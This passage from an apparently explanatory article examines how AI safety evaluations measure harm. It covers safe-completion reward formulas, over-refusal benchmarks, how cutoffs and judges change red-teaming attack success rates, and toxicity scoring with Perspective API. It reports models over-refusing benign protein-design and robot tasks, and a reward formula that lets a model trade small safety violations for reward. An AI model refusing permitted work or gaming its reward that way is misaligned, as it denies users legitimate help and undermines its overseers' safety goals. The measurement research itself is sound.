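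The product also lets a model gain reward by trading a small violation for more helpfulness. If the partial answer about thieves included more detail, its helpfulness might rise from 0.60 to 0.75 while its safety fell from 0.95 to 0.85. The reward would then rise from 0.57 to 0.64. In general, a 10% drop in the safety score still increases the reward if helpfulness rises by more than about 11%. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the formula only approximates that. Cubing the safety score would penalize violations more heavily, and the more detailed answer would then earn 0.46, less than the original's 0.51. Setting the safety score to 0 for any violation would prevent this trade, but it would also bring back a pass-or-fail line.

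One advantage of multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores, as OpenAI's formula does, is that an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. The reward in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) instead adds weighted scores for safety and helpfulness and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. An unsafe answer can still get credit for helpfulness under this formula, so the safety weight has to be large enough to outweigh that credit.

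### OpenAI's comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, which they sorted by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. Each model answered every prompt four times. An automatic grader marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

The experiments compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed from each other only in safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, training data and general ability. The table shows how the safe-completion model in each pair compared with the refusal-trained one.

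| | Controlled pair | Production pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on benign prompts | similar | higher |
| Safety on dual-use prompts | higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | similar | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts | slightly higher | higher |
| Helpfulness on malicious prompts | more than 1 point higher | much higher |
| Severity of unsafe answers | lower | lower |

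The controlled pair is better evidence about the training method. In that comparison, the safety gains were mostly limited to dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. The researchers think most of the extra failures were minor.

On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1 point, safety advice 2, and useful alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, so the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts doesn't mean that the model gave users part of what they asked for.

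The main safety measure is itself binary. An answer that slightly exceeds what the policy allows counts as unsafe, as do complete instructions for a serious crime. To distinguish such cases, the researchers had another grader rate the harmfulness of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful.

On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two controlled models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

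Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity and rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3. The researchers counted ratings of 2 and 3 as safe. In the controlled pair, 90% of the safe-completion model's answers were safe by this measure, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The binary figure understates the improvement, because the share of answers with the worst rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

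### Measuring over-refusal

When a cutoff decides which requests a model refuses, refusing a harmless one is a false positive. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, call XSTest the first benchmark dedicated to this error. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts that look dangerous, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that it adds 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would fit among the safe ones. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts.

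Both benchmarks allow more than two labels. XSTest separates full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. OR-Bench separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) follows a common practice and combines both kinds of refusal into a single over-refusal rate, which counts an evasive answer the same as an outright refusal.

Large models now do very well on XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and 15% to 45% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. The choice of benchmark made more difference than the choice of model. XSTest is still hard for small models with extra safety training. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary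 safety fine-tuning fully answered only 30% of the harmless prompts, and a different training method raised this to 54%.

A company's own tests can also show very different refusal rates from outside tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on benign requests. Yet Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments such as computer programs and games. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41%. Almost all of these refusals cited a restriction on cybersecurity content.

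Part of this over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. Under the cost rule, a company that thinks missing a cyberattack is far worse than blocking a programmer should choose a low cutoff.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers among 21 open models. The table shows four of those models on OR-Bench.

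| Model | Refusals of benign prompts | Harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two findings are compatible. Models that separate harmful from harmless requests equally well and differ only in how readily they refuse lie on one ROC curve, so a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic describes a change like this in tests of its coding tool, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. The correlation can disappear when some models are much better than others at telling requests apart, because they then lie on different curves. Qwen2.5-7B and Airavata-7B clearly differ in this ability.

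Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject lets a benchmark measure more directly whether a model can tell them apart. *TenetBench* (2026) does this with Russian requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 conflicting requests and only 7 of their harmless counterparts, so the subject alone doesn't explain its refusals.

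### Why refusal rates misrank models

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench to make this kind of comparison for biological research. It has 47 sets of three prompts, each asking for the same protein-design task with a different target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control in the dual-use version. In May 2026, the researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

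To measure how well a model separates the tasks, they used Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, which includes models that refuse everything or nothing.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
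| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but barely distinguished between toxins and ordinary human proteins. Grok 4.20 had the best J but ranked seventh by refusal rate. The overall rate can also rise without any gain in safety. It rose from 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Claude Opus 4.7, but both versions refused every dual-use prompt. Of the 23 prompts that only the newer version usually refused, 21 were benign.

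Newer models show the same problem in *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested them as screeners of biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar overall refusal rates, 47% and 44.5%, but Opus 4.8 was better at telling stand-ins for toxins from harmless items. Sonnet 5 refused 57 of 100 stand-ins and 37 of 100 harmless items, while Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless items. These counts would give J scores of 0.20 for Sonnet 5 and 0.53 for Opus 4.8.

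J also has a weakness, which is that it gives both kinds of error the same weight. With equal numbers of benign and dual-use prompts, Opus 4.5 does better than Grok 4.20 if wrongly answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly refusing a benign one. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a wrong answer would have to be more than about 1,600 times as bad for Opus 4.5 to do better. The best model therefore depends on who uses it and how much damage a wrong answer could do.

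It also depends on which requests a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench describe legitimate research, such as designing a molecule that binds to a toxin, so answering them isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful purpose. Replacing the dual-use prompts with these raised J from 0.13 to 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 96% of the harmful prompts, and lowered it from 0.38 to 0.06 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, ranks models by this version on its public leaderboard.

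Refusal rates also do not show how often a model gives partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts and fully answered 16%. For most of the rest, it helped with only part of the task. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. Weidener and colleagues did not check how dangerous the partial answers were. Such answers could range from harmless background information to a complete procedure with a warning.

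The tests measured whole services, including any filters, as well as the models themselves. Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 had the same general reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that filters or standard templates produced many of them. That may help explain why Opus 4.5 refused a third of the benign prompts in this study but only 0.23% of benign requests in Anthropic's own test, according to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. The two tests also used different prompts, and Anthropic is especially cautious about protein design.

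### The case for plain refusal

A plain refusal is easy to detect. Weidener and colleagues compared a search for refusal phrases with the verdicts of three judge models on 150 answers, and the two methods agreed 97.3% of the time. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges gave very similar over-refusal rates but often differed on which answers were harmful. A developer who trains a model to refuse a subject entirely can therefore measure success fairly reliably. Softer refusals are harder to count. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic classifier counted answers that directed users to support services as engaging with harmful requests, even though those answers did not do what the users asked.

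Partial help requires someone to judge how much detail is safe. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested how well models manage this. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models. For the dual-use versions, they also sorted the answers by type:

| Type of answer to a dual-use request | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General information on the original question | 58% |
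| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer | 52% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. Leaving out the steps didn't make an answer safe if it still explained weak points that someone could exploit. This is a serious problem for safe completions that rely on staying general, though the models probably gave general answers more often when the request was risky. Changing the task worked much better than staying general.

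For a quarter of the dual-use tasks, a model also gave safe answers to some paraphrases and unsafe answers to others. The study reduced a four-level harm score to safe or unsafe, so some of these reversals may reflect small differences near the cutoff. But they show that basing the decision on the answer instead of the request doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording. When asked separately about requests it had answered unsafely, GPT-5.4, whose developer uses safe-completion training, often correctly classified them as needing a restricted answer or a refusal.

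On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the grader's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.78 for dual-use prompts, compared with 0.17 for benign prompts and 0.21 for malicious ones. Human raters also disagreed with each other most about answers to dual-use prompts. The safety score in OpenAI's reward is therefore probably least reliable for the requests that safe completions are meant to handle.

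Suggesting an alternative adds a risk that a bare refusal doesn't have, because the alternative can be unsafe. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures this risk with a leakage rate, the share of suggested alternatives that are unsafe. If 80% of a model's refusals included an alternative and 5% of those alternatives were unsafe, 4% of the refusals would be unsafe.

The outcome of a plain refusal is also predictable, because the person gets nothing regardless of how the model judges the details. It is harder to predict which requests the model will refuse, as the test with the forty digits showed. Refusal can also be unnecessary. *SayDo* (2026) tests models as robot controllers. When OpenAI's GPT models controlled the robot step by step, they declined 84% of the tasks that could be completed safely.

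The choice between partial help and refusal depends on how bad an unsafe answer would be. Suppose partial help has a value of 1, a refusal has a value of 0, and an unsafe partial answer does C units of damage. Partial help is worthwhile if

chance of an unsafe answer × C < 1

C has to be below about 5.4 at the 19% rate for safer versions of a task, and below about 1.7 at the 58% rate for general answers. If a leaked detail could help someone build a biological weapon and C is 10,000, the chance of an unsafe answer would have to be below 0.01%, far lower than any rate measured in these tests. Plain refusal makes sense there, if the cutoff on requests catches the dangerous ones. For a question about how car thieves work, where an overly detailed answer does limited damage, partial help can be the better choice even if the model sometimes reveals too much.

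## How the cutoff changes evaluation results

A safety evaluation usually reduces a model's behavior to one rate, such as the share of its answers that count as harmful. Moving the cutoff changes that rate and can change which model looks safest.

### When two models swap rank

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Chatbot A often gives mildly harmful answers, such as insults or careless tips. Chatbot B rarely gives harmful answers, but the ones it gives are usually severely harmful.

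| Grade | Answers from A | Answers from B | A: this grade or higher | B: this grade or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 940 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

An evaluator who counts grades of 3 and above as harmful will report harm rates of 8% for A and 5% for B, and recommend B. With a cutoff of 4, the same grades give rates of 1% and 4%, and A looks safer.

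The last two columns are the chatbots' exceedance curves. The reported rate is the height of the curve at the cutoff, so the chatbot with the lower curve there looks safer. The ranking is the same at every cutoff only if the two curves never cross, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance (discussed in the section on average harm). These curves cross between 3 and 4. A reader who sees only one rate for each chatbot can't tell whether another cutoff would reverse the ranking.

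The average grade is 1.29 for A and 1.18 for B, which favors B, but averaging treats the step from 4 to 5 as no worse than the step from 1 to 2. If grades 2 to 5 instead count as 1, 3, 10 and 100 units of harm, A's answers total 520 units and B's total 2,690, so the ranking reverses. When the curves don't cross, every weighting that treats higher grades as worse gives the same ranking.

A crossing can also be due to chance. If 10 of A's 1,000 answers are severe and 40 of B's 1,000 are, the difference is clear. At the same rates, 100 answers each would include one severe answer from A and four from B, which could easily be luck. Strict cutoffs are the most vulnerable because few answers reach them. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) compares whole distributions of toxicity scores, and some of its tests allow small violations of dominance, so a brief crossing doesn't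 prevent a ranking.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows that changing how many of five judges must call an answer harmful can reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 4.8 looked slightly less safe than Claude Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough, but much safer when all five judges had to agree. Claude Fable 5 was the safest of the three at every setting.

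### Eight evaluators and the same answers

In red teaming, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to a classifier or judge.

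To see how much this matters, the researchers collected 2,080 answers from two small Meta models, using 520 harmful requests and two attack methods. They ran eight evaluators from the reviewed papers on the same answers. One searches for refusal phrases and counts an answer as a success if it finds none. Three are classifiers, and four use GPT-4o as the judge, each with different instructions. One of the researchers also labeled the 1,040 answers from the weaker attack by hand. The table shows the results for those answers.

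| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, grades 1 to 5 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
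| GPT-4o, grades 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates for the judge that grades from 1 to 5 use a cutoff of 3. Some of the reviewed papers count only the maximum grade as a success. Applying that rule to the same grades lowers the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%, because about 34 of the 48 successes no longer count.

The 0-to-10 judge's success rate barely changed, staying between 5.6% and 6.2% at the cutoffs tested. Its scores cluster at 0 and 10, so its exceedance curve is almost flat in between, and moving the cutoff there reclassifies few answers. A stable rate can still be inaccurate, and this judge raised 24 false alarms by the annotator's standard. The 1-to-5 judge found 48 successes at a cutoff of 3, the same number as the annotator, but 16 of them were answers the annotator had not counted as successes.

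The HarmBench classifier rated attacks on Llama-2 as more successful than attacks on Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation model rated them the other way around. Only the moderation model's difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

The two evaluators made different kinds of errors, so moving a cutoff wouldn't necessarily resolve this disagreement. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the annotator did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. The moderation model scored each answer without the request, and a refusal that mentions bombs can look violent.

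All eight evaluators did agree on which attack worked better, putting the stronger one ahead by 58 to 91 percentage points on both models.

The study's most important limitation is that one annotator, the first author, supplied all the human labels. Another person might have labeled some answers differently, and with only 48 successes, a few changes would noticeably alter the counts of misses and false alarms. The annotator also couldn't always tell whether a claim was false, such as one about the history of an unfamiliar country. But the human labels matter only for deciding which evaluator was right. The drop from 4.6% to 1.3% and the disagreement about which model was weaker don't depend on them.

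The models are also old and small, the requests were in English and came from one dataset, and all four judges used GPT-4o. The judges' instructions differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of adding written criteria.

### Changing what counts as harm

Changing the criterion can reorder models even more than changing the cutoff. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, sent 32 models requests for hazardous biological designs and measured how often each model refused and how often its answer contained something that specialist software rated as both plausible and hazardous.

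The two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.05). Ten models refused nothing, and their rates of hazardous output ranged from 0% to 24.4%. GPT-5.2 refused 42% of requests and had almost the same rate of hazardous output as DeepSeek-V3, which refused none. Many of the low rates reflected a lack of skill rather than caution. Frequent refusal still mattered, since the five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had rates of 1.1% or less. The ratings are software predictions, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

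An evaluator can also rank answers in the wrong order, which no cutoff can fix. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this without cutoffs, by checking whether nearly 20 existing evaluators scored harmful answers higher than harmless answers to the same requests. The best evaluator reached 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges based on language models tended to overrate answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful, even when instructed to treat such answers as harmless.

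Two older measures of word overlap, ROUGE and METEOR, did better than those judges. Both measures compare each answer with a harmful reference answer to the same request, and evaluators often don't have one.

### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and the evaluation must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

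Red-teaming comparisons have similar mismatches. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack generated 392 answers to each request and was counted as successful if the one that looked most harmful was actually harmful, while the rival generated only one answer. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

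Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each to test the effect of repetition alone. They got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the most successful attack on that model had a success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of these attacks' apparent power may come from repeated attempts.

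The requests can also fail to measure harm. Some of those 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, had harmless answers. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, so a model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

Even with good requests, a judge can make more errors on one model's answers than on another's. The reported success rate is the share of answers that the judge flags, so it depends on the judge's recall and false positive rate as well as on the true rate. In an example from the paper, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge's overall accuracy is 80% for both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model's answers, and 90% and 30%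 on the second's.

False positives matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. If both models had a true rate of 5%, the same judge would report 19% and 33%, and most of the reported successes would be false alarms. In practice, an earlier team noticed that its judges often wrongly labeled one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

### At least one toxic answer in 25

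Repeated sampling has long been part of toxicity testing. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had language models continue the first halves. They generated 25 continuations per prompt, scored them with Perspective API and reported two measures:

- expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts
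- toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more

Longpre et al. and Welbl et al. both used the toxicity probability in the filtering experiments described earlier. For non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 50%, but this doesn't mean that half of its continuations were toxic.

If each continuation independently has a chance p of scoring 0.5 or more, the chance that at least one of 25 does is

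1 − (1 − p)^25

If each continuation has a 1% chance of scoring 0.5 or higher, the chance that all 25 stay below 0.5 is 0.99^25, or about 78%. That leaves about a 22% chance of at least one toxic continuation.

| Chance per continuation | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 3% | 53% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-3's 50% would correspond to a chance of about 2.7% per continuation. The table also shows that the measure is sensitive to small differences between fairly safe models but hardly separates very toxic ones. Raising the chance per continuation from 10% to 20% increases the measure by less than 7 percentage points.

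The measure also depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. A model with a 1% risk of producing toxic text on every prompt has a toxicity probability of 22%. A model with a 50% risk on one prompt in 50 and no risk elsewhere also produces toxic text in 1% of continuations, but its toxicity probability is only 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made a model's choice of words more random. Except at the most random settings, the success rate for single answers stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more requests had at least a small chance of succeeding.

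Expected maximum toxicity needs no cutoff, but it describes only the worst of the 25 continuations, so it can rank methods differently from the toxicity probability. Gehman and colleagues compared a filter that bans obscene words with a method that makes toxic words less likely. On toxic prompts, the word filter had a lower expected maximum toxicity (0.68 compared with 0.70) but a higher toxicity probability (81% compared with 80%). These differences are tiny, but they would be consistent with the filter removing the most extreme words and leaving many borderline continuations in place.

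Both measures rise with the number of continuations, so methods can be compared only when they use the same number. Gehman and colleagues generated 10 per prompt for PPLM, a slow method that steers a model's internal signals, and 25 for the other methods. On nontoxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, 17%, ahead of 23% for further training on nontoxic text. If every prompt carried the same risk, 17% over 10 continuations would become 37% over 25. Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure would be lower, but PPLM's lead may come from its smaller number of continuations.

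### Perspective API's silent changes

Retraining the classifier behind a score can also change what a cutoff of 0.5 means. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective API in February 2023. The original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% by these counts, although the paper gives it as 49%. The texts and the cutoff were the same, but the newer version of the classifier gave many of them lower scores.

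The change affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models and adds new ones over time. HELM kept each model's original toxicity scores, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models, the toxic share of outputs changed for 13 of them, and 24 models changed rank. The models were so close together that one of OpenAI's moved from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top.

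Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. One method, published only months earlier, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper and 23.6% after rescoring. The paper's scores for older methods came from a single 2021 paper, so part of the new method's apparent advantage came from the newer version of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored every method's outputs at the same time, the new method looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in the published comparison.

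They also found that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while its code requires a score above 0.5. This hardly matters when scores are finely graded, but with grades from 1 to 5, choosing "3 or more" instead of "more than 3" can change the result a lot. Chatbot A's rate would be 8% under the first rule and 1% under the second.

Some researchers avoided Perspective early on. *Cedille* (2022), which introduced a French language model, used the open classifier Detoxify instead because Perspective's models changed over time and nobody outside Google could obtain them.

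### What the shutdown means

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for scoring toxicity. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers and to filter training data in 29. They often converted its scores to yes-or-no labels, using cutoffs such as 0.7 that they chose for a single study and didn't always report. Jigsaw had normalized the scores on a collection that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of toxicity on ordinary web text.

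After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat Pozzobon's check, score a new model's outputs on the scale used in earlier papers, or recompute a published toxicity rate. Comparing old and new models will require running another classifier on both sets of outputs, which is possible only if the older team published theirs.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts. Developers of a new classifier can use it to see where their scores differ from Perspective's. It cannot supply scores for new text, and the researchers recommend it only for historical comparison.

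None of the replacements examined has both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service. Guard models follow a written policy, but users often don't record which version of the policy they supplied.

Many researchers will probably use general language models instead, and these make different errors. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Among comments that most human raters considered nontoxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

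This bias changes conclusions about how people talk to each other. Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity appears to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when measured with Haiku's labels. It falls by 0.12 points when measured with the human labels.

In a test by Yue and Vance, moving the cutoff until the new tool flagged as many comments as people did failed to correct the trend. They had Haiku grade a smaller sample of comments from 0 to 100. Toxicity still seemed to rise, by 0.23 points per level, while the human labels showed a fall of 0.16. Matching the number of flags does not ensure that the tool flags the same comments as people. In the same test, an open model called Gemma agreed with people less often than Haiku did but correctly showed toxicity falling, so a researcher who chose the tool with the higher agreement would have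 reached the wrong conclusion.

### When rankings hold

Model rankings often stay similar when researchers change how they score answers. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) provides the most direct test of cutoffs, although it evaluates how models judge personality, not how harmful they are. It ranked 27 models under 27 combinations of cutoffs, and the rank correlation with the default ranking stayed at or above 0.925. The top three changed only at the strictest setting for one of the scores, where even the best model's rate fell to about 4.7% and chance had more influence.

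Studies of harm have more often changed the judge than the cutoff:

- *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a test of safety in Bengali, had two judges assess the same 15,822 answers. Their overall attack success rates were 53.6% and 50.0%, and their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.981.
- *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which covers Korean cultural risks, combined judges' verdicts under four different rules. On one set of tests, the average success rate was 33.1% with one judge alone and 24.0% with another, but the most and least vulnerable of the 12 models were the same under every rule.
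- *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how models respond to physical risks, rescored five models with two other judges. One kept the original ranking. The other reordered only three models whose original scores were within 1.9 points of each other, and only on one of the two sets of tests.
- *SHARP* (2026) ranked 11 models by their worst social harms. Leaving out one judge at a time did not change the ranking much, although the judges agreed only moderately about which prompts led to the most harm.

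Changing the judge can change every rate in a comparison without changing its conclusion. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that attack success on one model fell from 79% to 32% between two test conditions when scored by an older judge, and from 68% to 21% when a newer, stricter judge scored the same stored answers. Both sets of scores support the conclusion that attacks succeed less often in the second condition. But a reader who compared the older judge's 32% with the newer judge's 21% would mistake the change of judge for a drop in attack success.

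In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge assess six models' answers to 400 requests, using 12 versions of its instructions that all defined harm in the same way. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. The ranking of the models was mostly stable, with two versions agreeing on the order of about 94% of model pairs on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate every time, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it.

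Models in the middle of the ranking changed places. GLM-5's rate was 7.9% with one set of judge instructions and 15.0% with another, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 5.8% and 16.8%. The size of the change also depended on the type of harm. For copyright, the rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points, perhaps because people disagree about whether a close paraphrase is a violation. For harassment, the judge found no harmful answers with any wording, so the rate stayed at zero.

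Exceedance curves help explain this pattern. If one model is much more harmful than another at most levels of severity, a moderate change of cutoff or judge will rarely reverse their order. Models with similar rates have curves that lie close together and can easily cross. A high correlation across many models mostly reflects the large gaps, so it is little help in choosing between the best two. The judge comparisons are also weaker evidence about cutoffs, because two judges can agree on the ranking at one cutoff even if the ranking changes at a stricter one.

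### What a report should state

Wan, Chouldechova, Zhang, Pozzobon and their colleagues give overlapping advice on reporting. Together with the problem of crossing curves, it suggests that an evaluation should include:

- **The criterion.** Readers need to know whether an answer counts as harmful when the model merely complies, or only when the answer could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted attempted help with weapons even if it wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if someone might believe it.
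- **The judge.** This includes the model's exact version, its full instructions and the date of scoring. Evaluators should also check a sample of answers by hand and report the judge's errors separately for each model tested.
- **The cutoff.** The report should say whether a score equal to the cutoff counts, how many answers the model gave to each request, and whether one harmful answer was enough.
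- **The distribution of scores.** The number of answers at each grade lets readers apply their own cutoff. Publishing the answers as well lets other researchers rescore them when a judge changes or disappears.
- **Results at several cutoffs.** These should come with margins of error, since strict cutoffs leave few harmful answers to count.

For benchmarks that add models over time, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too.

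For the two invented chatbots, the results would fit in a small table. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Cutoff | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
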